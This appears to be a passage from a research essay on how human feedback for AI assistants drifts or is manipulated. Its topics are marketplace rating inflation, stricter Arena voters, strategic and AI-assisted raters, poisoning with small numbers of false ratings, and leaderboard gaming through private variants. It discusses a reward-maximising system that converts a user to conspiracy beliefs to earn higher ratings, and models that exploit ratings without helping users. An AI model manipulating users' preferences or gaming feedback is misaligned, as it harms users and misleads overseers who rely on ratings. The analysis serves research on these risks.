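The best-measured example comes from a large website where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the average rating there rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

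To check whether the freelancers had simply got better, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with employers' written comments. They trained a model on the earliest comments to predict the accompanying stars, then applied it to later ones. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. The researchers attribute the 0.61-star difference, about 68% of the rise, to lower standards. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

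The exact share of the rise due to inflation is uncertain. The estimate fell to 57% when the researchers trained the model on comments from a later period. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35–45% or more, and the abstract of the 2022 journal version attributes "much of" the rise to inflation. Comments may also have become more generous, in which case the method understates the fall in standards.

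Filippas and colleagues trace the inflation to the cost of giving a bad rating. A bad rating can lose a freelancer future work, and the employer feels part of that loss, through guilt or the freelancer's complaints. In their model, employer $i$ hides a bad experience if

$$b\le c_i\,\Delta w$$

where $b$ is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, $\Delta w$ is the pay the freelancer would lose and $c_i$ is the share of that loss the employer feels. They argue that inflation then feeds on itself: as bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, so fewer employers are willing to give one.

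The simplest version of the model does not produce this spiral. Suppose half the freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If every employer rates honestly, a bad rating lowers a freelancer's expected pay by 0.36 compared with a good rating, where a good job is worth 1. As fewer employers rate honestly, the loss shrinks towards 0.18, because a good rating no longer raises pay by much. The pay of badly rated freelancers falls over time only under a further assumption, for instance that some work is so bad that employers always report it, and that only weak freelancers produce it.

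A change on the website gives better evidence about the cause. The company had begun asking employers for a private rating that neither freelancers nor other employers could see, and employers were franker in it. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not rehire a freelancer, 28% gave more than four stars in public. In March 2015, the website announced that it would publish averages of the private ratings, updating them only after every five new ratings so that freelancers could not tell who had given which. The private ratings began to rise at once, while the comments changed little. Individual employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so they probably gave higher ratings because they were reluctant to harm freelancers, though freelancers may also have started asking for higher private ratings. This mild form of deliberate misreporting appeared as soon as other people's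 decisions depended on the ratings.

Inflation also made the ratings less informative. Differences between freelancers explained 68% of the variation in ratings in 2007 but only 30% in 2016. Filippas and colleagues assume that freelancers' abilities were as widely spread in 2016 as in 2007. If so, the ratings had lost more than half of their information about who was good.

Few people are likely to feel guilty about giving a chatbot a thumbs-down, and Filippas and colleagues expect little rating inflation for products such as films. The marketplace data show how far rating standards can drift, but they are weak evidence of which way standards will drift for assistants.

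### Stricter votes on Arena

Voters on Arena became harsher over time. They could choose a winner, call a tie, or vote that both answers were bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

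Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that would have removed the rise if something other than the voters' standards had caused it:

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 points |
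| Changes to the voting page | Votes between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 points |
| Different voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Different voters and different models | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 points |

People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They therefore probably brought the higher standard with them, and the obvious explanation is that they had used better assistants elsewhere. If so, standards rise gradually, because seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next.

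The data do not show why voters changed. Chen and colleagues had no record of which other assistants people used, and the average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line with time, so any other factor that grew steadily would fit the voting data equally well. Another possibility is that voters became better at spotting errors without expecting more. The log identifies voters by network address, so votes recorded for one voter may come from several people.

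Users' rising standards can hide improvements in the models. Chen and colleagues calculate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet the share of comparisons in which voters rejected both answers rose slightly over that period, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Someone who tracked only this share would have concluded that the models had not improved.

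In *Tailored to you* (2026), by contrast, participants in every group rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. They kept returning to one chatbot and may have learned what it was good for, whereas Arena voters judged unnamed models against whatever else they had used. Expectations also affect users' impressions in the short run. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants used models that were described accurately or misleadingly. Describing the same model as state-of-the-art or as entry-level changed people's impressions of it but not how well they did their tasks.

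### Why pairwise votes hide the shift

A ranking built from pairwise choices can miss a change in standards entirely. Suppose the chance that a user approves an answer with score $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-r)}}$$

where $r$ is the user's standard. Take two answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.4. At a standard of 0, users give the better answer a thumbs-up 77% of the time and the other 60% of the time. If the standard rises to 1, approval drops to 55% and 35%. But a user who chooses between them compares $1.2-r$ with $0.4-r$, so the standard cancels out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins 69% of the time in both periods.

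Arena's votes followed this pattern in 2024. Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that rate showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 percentage points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when far fewer people voted.

Scores can still shift slightly, depending on how a ranking treats votes without a winner. In their ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that have a winner, and the share of votes with a winner falls from 64% to 50%. Its lead then shrinks from about 75 points to 58, although nobody's preference between the two models has changed.

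When users compare two answers, a rise in their standards cancels out only if it applies equally to both. If users become stricter about accuracy but not about tone, a charming wrong answer will lose more often than it used to, and preference pairs from different years will conflict. The problem is more basic for thumbs ratings, because a reward model trained on several years of them learns from a mixture of standards.

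A company can correct for a shared shift by keeping some unchanged models in circulation. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen models. In pairs that included a given model, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for seventeen of the models. The researchers then estimated the monthly shift from pairs without that model and subtracted it, which cut the average rise to 0.19 points. They suggest that asking people to judge a fixed set of saved answers would be stricter, since even an unchanged model receives new prompts. They also recommend keeping the uncorrected figure, because users' needs may really have grown.

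### Changes in who rates and what they ask

Pairwise votes do not protect against drift caused by changes in the prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

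A model's score is an average over the prompts it receives. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues gave model B a 90% chance of beating model D on one type of task and 20% on another. B beats D 76% of the time when 80% of prompts are of the first type, but only 34% of the time when 20% are, even though neither model has changed.

The Bradley–Terry model can handle this as long as every model being ranked keeps receiving votes. In the simulation, the mix moved from the first type of task to the second halfway through. When all four models stayed to the end, the ranking reflected their performance over the whole period. When the researchers retired D at the halfway point, its score was still based on the old prompts, and the final order changed. D and one other model ranked lower than they should have, while B and the fourth model ranked higher.

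The topics people bring to an assistant can change overall even if no individual user changes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the overall trends came from differences between people who had started at different times, not from changes in each person's use. This is compatible with the Arena results, since newcomers can bring new topics while everyone's standards rise. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) suggests that prompts may also change because people expect more of assistants as they get to know them, but its evidence for this change over time is a close reading of only 30 pairs of prompts.

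Turnover among raters can lower an unchanged product's score. Earlier research on online reviews found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do. Similarly, enthusiasts might be the first to rate an assistant's new feature, and approval would then fall as ordinary users arrived. Comparing each user with themselves over time, as Chen and colleagues did, removes this effect.

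### When assistants change what users want

Using an assistant can also change a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out what this means for training. Reinforcement learning normally maximises one fixed reward function. In their framework the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, and the AI's actions can alter $\theta$. A system that collects approval as it goes maximises

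$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the AI's action, and $\theta_t$ the person's state of mind at that moment.

Their main example is a man called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer who rates each later theory at +100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him. Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he is already a believer when training starts, the system will try to keep him one.

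Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some unwanted influence on those preferences or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They also showed that the influence can seem welcome when the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation.

This creates a problem for feedback that correcting for rating standards cannot solve. After his conversion, Bob's ratings perfectly predict what he now wants. Whether they are informative about an answer's real value depends on whether his earlier or his current preferences define that value.

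Recent experiments show that a few weeks of use can shift preferences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for how engaging they were, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two and stayed stable.

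Yet after a month, people who had used the warm versions were more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points. A single session had no such effect a month later. A company that asked users how engaging the assistant was would have seen its appeal decline, but might have seen demand grow if it had counted returning users instead. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the single-session preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will like this warmth in the long run.

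Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

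In the same experiments, people who had wanted to talk to an AI rated the conversation more highly than people who had wanted a human, although a language model judged the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups. If using AI leads more people to prefer it, ratings could rise without any improvement in the answers. This would work against the decline in ratings that comes from growing familiarity with better models.

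Sycophancy may similarly change what people compare an assistant with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its main finding, followed people through twelve sessions over three weeks. A user who now finds talking with friends more tiring may rate a flattering assistant higher than before.

### Where long-run data are missing

None of these studies tracks ratings of an unchanged assistant for years alongside an independent measure of value. Chen and colleagues' log ends in August 2024, before companies released any of today's leading models, and doesn't record whether answers worked. The trials of influence lasted a month at most. Meta's retention analysis covered users' first two weeks and came before the company trained on hearts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar concern about datasets of people's moral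 choices. These datasets often come from a single session, so developers cannot tell whether a person's view will last.

AI companies can better fill the gap because they can link ratings to model versions and to what users did next. Without such data, nobody can tell whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of assistants have drifted as much as star ratings did in the freelance marketplace.

### A test that separates drift from exploitation

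A company could measure drift and exploitation separately by keeping a random group of users on an unchanged model while everyone else uses versions trained on feedback. A general rise in standards should affect both groups equally, because they hear about the same new products and can try the same rival assistants, but only the second group's model can have learned to exploit ratings.

The company also needs an outcome that is harder to flatter than a rating, such as whether the user's code still works a week later. If both the rating and the outcome are yes or no, informativeness is

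$$\rho^2=\frac{q(1-q)(a-f)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $q$ is the share of tasks that succeed, $a$ and $f$ are the shares of successes and failures that get a thumbs-up, and $p$ is the overall share of thumbs-up. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Group | Tasks that succeed | Thumbs-up after success | Thumbs-up after failure | Thumbs-up overall | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, January | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 |
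| Unchanged model, December | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 0.27 |
| Trained model, December | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.09 |

With the unchanged model, users approve fewer successes and fewer failures in December than in January. Their standards have risen, and informativeness has fallen by 0.09. With the trained model, informativeness is a further 0.18 lower because users approve 40% of failures instead of 10%. Training therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss.

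Without the unchanged model for comparison, the company would have missed most of the exploitation. It would have seen approval rise only 5 points, from 50% to 55%, with no change in task success. But stricter standards alone would have lowered approval to 35%, so training raised it by 20 points without helping users finish more tasks.

The two models will often differ in how many tasks succeed, which affects $\rho^2$ even if users rate in the same way, so it helps to also compare the gap between approval rates for successful and failed tasks. In the example, the gap starts at 60 points and ends at 50 for the unchanged model and 30 for the trained one. With a thousand rated tasks in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 8 points. Because so few users rate unprompted, the company should ask a random sample of them for ratings. This also prevents a change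 in who rates from looking like drift.

The comparison works only if standards change equally in both groups, but a year with a flattering assistant may change what its users expect, as the month-long trials suggest. To check, the company could ask some users from each group to rate the same saved answers in December, without saying which model wrote them. If the two groups' ratings differ, the trained model has changed its users' standards, and the subtraction will give the wrong figure for how much of the loss is drift.

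The company should also keep the unchanged group small, because its members miss a year of improvements, and replace anyone who leaves with another randomly chosen user. Measuring outcomes is a harder problem, because nobody can test marriage advice the way they can test code.

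## Raters who report strategically

Employers on the freelance marketplace mostly inflated their private ratings because they were reluctant to harm someone. Other people have more selfish reasons to misreport their judgement. A user may want an assistant to share their politics, a fan or a competitor may want to help or harm a product, and a paid rater may want to finish sooner. All of these people are strategic raters. The evidence on people who want to steer a model is mostly theorems, the evidence on sabotage comes mostly from laboratory tests, and field measurements exist only for paid work.

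### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose five raters say how blunt an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company uses the average. Their honest answers are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which average 6. The rater who wants 4 can report 0 instead and pull the average down to 5.2.

If the company uses the median (the middle value when the reports are in order), this lie does not change the result, which is still 6. Reporting 10 would raise the median to 7, which is further from what this rater wants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that misreporting never helps under a median if a rater only wants the result to be close to their own ideal.

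When the company averages the reports, the other raters also have a reason to exaggerate. The reports settle at 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, where nobody can gain by changing their answer. The average is 6 again, so the lying hasn't changed the assistant. But the squared correlation between what people report and what they want has fallen from 1 to 0.75, and the company can no longer tell a rater who wants 7 from one who wants 8.

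Raters who only choose between pairs of responses can still exaggerate, by choosing more consistently than their preferences warrant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a mild preference for short answers might choose them 60% of the time, which implies a score gap of 0.4. If the same rater chooses them 95% of the time instead, the implied gap is 2.9.

### The damage one rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse raters who want to steer a model towards their own preferences. Each of $k$ raters labels $n$ preference pairs. Each rater values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between raters. The company wants the model with the highest average value across raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by labelling according to false weights,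 whatever the other raters do.

Two existing methods designed for raters with conflicting preferences fail this test. One maximises average value, and the other maximises the value to the worst-off rater. The paper gives a small example of how the averaging method fails. One rater cares only about the first of two features, which could be directness, and the other cares only about the second, which could be warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warmth.

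| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the rater who wants directness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the rater who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total from honest reports | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the rater who wants directness also claims to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie makes the company choose B. The liar gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose nine raters each value answer A at 1, and a tenth values it at 0 and answer B at 0.01. B also has some feature that nobody cares about, such as a way of formatting lists. If the tenth rater pretends to value that feature at slightly more than 9, B wins, and the real total value falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The example requires a method that lets one person claim a preference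 as strong as everyone else's combined. A company that gave every rater's preferences the same total strength would block this lie, though not the one about warmth.

Companies usually train a single reward model on everyone's pooled labels, without estimating each rater's preferences separately. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this pooling can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, and this can give raters a reason to lie about their preferences.

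For example, three raters compare four answers in every possible pair. Two of them prefer A, then B, C and D. The third prefers B, then A, C and D. A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels ranks A highest. If the third rater claims that A is also worse than C and D, A has only six wins and B ranks highest. The rater lied only about A against two poor answers, so an auditor who checked only the close comparison between A and B would find nothing wrong.

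### Why strategyproof methods perform badly

A company could choose a method that no rater can manipulate, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. It holds that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no voter can ever gain by lying, then the rule always follows one fixed voter. (Rules that use chance have slightly more freedom, but the same bound applies.)

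A rule that follows one rater can lose most of the possible value. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but the rule picks the one rater's favourite, which has a total value of 1. This is a worst case. If the raters largely agreed, following any one of them would lose little value.

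### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions about the problem. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the weight each rater gives each feature, meaning the weights that make the rater's choices most likely. It adds a margin of error around each estimate and takes the median across raters separately for each feature. The margins allow many possible medians. The algorithm is called pessimistic because it judges each policy by its lowest value across those medians, then chooses the policy for which that value is highest.

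The crucial assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently. Whether it should be warmer then depends only on the sign of the median weight on warmth. A rater who likes warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive number is still positive, and pretending to dislike warmth can only hurt them. The assumption failed in the earlier example because the company had to choose between answers A and B, so more directness meant less warmth. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, for example between brevity and completeness.

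The algorithm also assumes that the features are known, that value is a weighted sum of them, and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even then it is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can leave some reward for lying. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the second bound's own coverage factor, the limits are

$$\text{gain from lying}\;\lesssim\;\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{loss of average value}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

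where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit on what a liar can gain.

The last term is a serious obstacle for user feedback. It grows with the number of raters, so with ten times as many people, each would have to label a hundred times as many pairs to keep the term constant. A few hundred paid raters might label thousands of pairs each, but millions of users who click a button now and then cannot, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance about their feedback.

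A median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three raters give a feature a weight of +1 and two give it −5. The median is +1, so the model adopts the feature, although the average is −1.4 and the raters are worse off overall. The theorem's first term assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join. This holds when preferences are roughly symmetric, but with these proportions the gap would remain no matter how many people took part.

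Another approach is to record only which answer each person prefers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that deciding each question by a separate vote between two answers is strategyproof. A voter can't exaggerate the strength of a preference if the vote records only its direction. Following the preferences of one person chosen at random is also strategyproof. But their proofs start from preferences the company already knows, whereas a reward model has to predict preferences on prompts nobody has rated. A label on one prompt can change the answer to another, so a rater may still have a reason to lie.

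### Steering with honest ratings

Whoever assigns the rating tasks can steer a model even if every rater is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of two raters: Alice, who is stricter about health, and Bob, who is stricter about politics. If Alice rates the health answers and Bob the political ones, both sets will get more "unsafe" labels than if they swapped.

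The researchers tested this with existing judgements of whether chatbot replies were unsafe. They simulated a project in which 104 people each judged three replies and each reply had three judges. They used people's past judgements to steer some assignments towards "unsafe" labels, and compared these with assignments that ignored past judgements. Each person's workload and each reply's gender balance were the same in both. In one split of the data, a model trained on the steered labels flagged 63 percentage points more of the new replies as unsafe. In three other versions, the increase was between 5 and 9 points, and in one of these the margin of error included zero.

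Counting how many ratings each person or group contributed would not have revealed the steering. Liu and colleagues found that making some assignments by a fixed rule that ignored past judgements reduced the steering on a task with road videos. They reused old ratings in their experiments and do not claim that any company has assigned raters this way.

### How few false ratings can change a model

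People who want to harm a product or plant a claim in it can do so without understanding how a company combines preferences, as long as enough of their false ratings reach the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on a mixture of honest and false ratings. About 100 false ratings, which one user could give, measurably changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, even when mixed with 10,000 honest ratings.

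The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers attribute this to the false ratings all pushing the model in the same direction, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and so do little to counteract them. If this holds for larger models, a company can't rely on a growing number of honest users to dilute an attack.

The effect on facts was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. In a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 ratings were false, a model repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the filters that commercial developers use. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which existing defences gave limited protection against raters who reverse their labels.

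Hostile raters do more damage than careless ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta compared the two by simulation in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small model on 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages, with half of the raters behaving badly, far more than a company should expect. They then tried removing raters whose whole record looked suspicious, along with any remaining doubtful examples.

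| Behaviour of half the raters | Error without screening | Error with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, like the rest | 4% | 5% |
| Careless, with mostly random labels | 16% | 8% |
| Hostile, with most labels reversed | 31% | 12% |
| Hostile, with only subtly unsafe messages, all labelled safe | 21% | 28% |

Screening raters by their whole records worked well against people who lied about all kinds of messages, because their disagreements with the model accumulated. But it made the result worse against people who submitted only messages that were already difficult for the model.

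### Campaigns to raise or lower ratings

There is no well-documented case of users organising to up-rate or down-rate an AI assistant through its feedback buttons. Users have organised for and against ChatGPT, but by other means.

The closest case is the movement to save GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and Altman restored it for paying customers. In a Reddit post that Willison quotes, Altman said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Usage is also a feedback signal, so this gave the model's fans a reason to send it more messages. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, supporters launched a public campaign, according to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Fortune (2026) also covered the protests.

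People hostile to OpenAI have chosen a more direct way to hurt it than strategic ratings. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) describes a boycott whose organisers urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app. A cancelled subscription costs the company money immediately, while a thumbs-down has an uncertain effect on a future model.

The lack of documented campaigns is weak evidence that none has happened, because only the company sees the ratings and it has little reason to publicise an attack. Public leaderboards are a more obvious target, since false votes there can change a ranking that customers read.

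### When a small minority matters

One objection is that most users have no reason to misreport, because one thumbs-up among millions will not noticeably change the next model and an honest click takes no more effort than a dishonest one. Data from BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, support this view. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to judge a sample of the bot's messages. The workers considered 90% of the messages that users had liked to be good, compared with 38% of those marked as off topic.

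About 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot, but their ratings were still informative. If we use the crowd workers' verdict as a proxy for value, the published figures imply that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had an informativeness of about 0.22 in ordinary conversations and 0.14 in hostile ones. Many people who enjoyed provoking the bot still rated its messages roughly as others would.

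But a small group can matter because honest users rate so rarely. Let $s$ be the share of users who are strategic, $R$ the share of messages they rate and $r$ the share that everyone else rates. If both groups send equally many messages, the strategic users' share of all ratings is

$$\frac{sR}{sR+(1-s)\,r}$$

On Meta's later assistant, about one message in a thousand received a heart. If one user in 10,000 is strategic and gives a heart to every message, these users supply about 9% of all hearts. BlenderBot's users rated about 4.5% of its messages, and at that rate the same strategic users would supply only 0.2% of the ratings.

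The group's share can be much higher on a narrow subject. Suppose honest users send 10,000 messages about a particular medicine and leave ten hearts. If 100 people who want to promote it each send one message and give the reply a heart, they supply 100 of the 110 hearts. The company's overall statistics would hardly change, but a reward model would learn which replies about that medicine to score highly almost entirely from its promoters. This assumes that the group agrees on what it wants. Ratings from political activists on opposite sides would partly cancel out, though they would still outnumber the few honest ones.

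### Paid raters who use AI

Paid raters have a stronger reason to misreport than most users, since those paid per task earn more by working faster. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention among the problems of collecting labels and discusses payment schemes that could reward honesty. Raters used to save effort by clicking at random. If a fifth of the labels are random, informativeness falls to $0.8^2$, or 64%, of its former value, but collecting more labels can make up for that loss.

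Raters can now ask a language model to do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand over to a model, and the researchers were unsure how far the figure applied to other work.

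The best recent evidence comes from online surveys, which AI agents can now complete from start to finish. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that worked best, which checked for signs such as unnatural typing or following instructions that only a machine could read. Every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people.

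On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed the tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 9% and 20%. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the rate among the verified people. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. But the tests could also miss people who asked a model for advice and typed the answer themselves, which would be an easy way to cheat when choosing between two answers.

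These responses also changed the results. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average among Mechanical Turk respondents was well above that of the verified people, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

Cost provides some protection for now. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. This protection would be weaker for rating tasks that pay more and will shrink as agents get cheaper. None of these studies measured people who label preference pairs for AI companies, so the 6–41% range shows that the problem is plausible there, but not how common it is.

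AI-generated labels are harder to spot than random clicks because they look like careful work. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an agent can answer questions about a shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used one. Similarly, a language model can give good reasons for preferring one reply to a grieving user over another, but its choice adds no new information about how a person would feel reading that reply.

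Companies that check raters against one another could even mistake these labels for better ones. Suppose human raters each pick the answer users would prefer 75% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs, and a majority vote of three is right 84% of the time. Now suppose all three secretly consult the same language model, which is also right 75% of the time and gives all three the same choice. They agree on every pair, but their majority vote is right only 75% of the time because all three labels repeat a single judgement. If the language model also has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, the reward model will learn it.

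Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest treating such uniformity as a warning sign, since AI outputs vary much less than people's. A company that scored its raters on agreement would instead reward those who used the model and drop those who still read the answers.

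## How AI companies compete for arena votes

A company can climb a public leaderboard without improving its model, even if every voter is honest. It can test many versions and publish only the best score, train on past voters' prompts and choices, or adapt the style of its answers to voters' taste. Outsiders can also cast false votes, which requires different defences. Most of the evidence concerns Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley.

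Small advantages matter because the top scores are close together. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the arena's text ranking with 1507 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 reported that by 30 November the model had lost only 3 points but had dropped to sixth place. First and tenth place were 26 points apart, so the leader would win only about 54% of its votes against the tenth model. Ten more points would have tied the eighth model with the third.

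### Publishing the best of many variants

An arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it can be too high or too low by chance. If a company submits several equally good variants of a model under anonymous labels and publishes only the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high, because the company has picked the luckiest variant. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 10 scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 27 about 2.0.

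The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. For a model facing equally strong opponents, it is about $347/\sqrt{N}$ points after $N$ votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
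| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

This advantage fades as new votes come in, because the chosen variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. If the old votes still count, a 13-point error after 3,000 votes halves after another 3,000 and falls to about 1 point after 27,000.

The gain is larger, and lasts, if the variants really differ. Let $\sigma_q$ be the spread of their scores due to quality, $\sigma_s$ the spread due to how much voters like their style, and $\sigma_e$ the standard error. If the three are independent, the best variant scores above the average one by

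$$c_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $c_n$ is the multiplier from the table, and each source contributes in proportion to its variance. Suppose quality varies by 10 points, style by 20 and chance by 6.3. The best of 27 then scores 46 points above the average variant, compared with 13 when all the variants were equally good. Of those 46 points, 9 come from quality, 34 from style and 3 from luck. Fresh votes will remove only the 3.

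This is best-of-n selection again, but the candidates are whole models instead of drafts, and voters rather than a reward model judge them. If the style doesn't make answers better, most of the company's gain is exploitation, even though everyone voted sincerely.

### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that companies were testing variants in this way. In 2024, the AI company Cohere noticed that Arena was showing its model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. When it asked about this, it learned that some companies were privately testing several variants. Cohere's researchers, with colleagues from universities and other institutes, then collected records of 2 million comparisons, which Arena calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers acknowledge that Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

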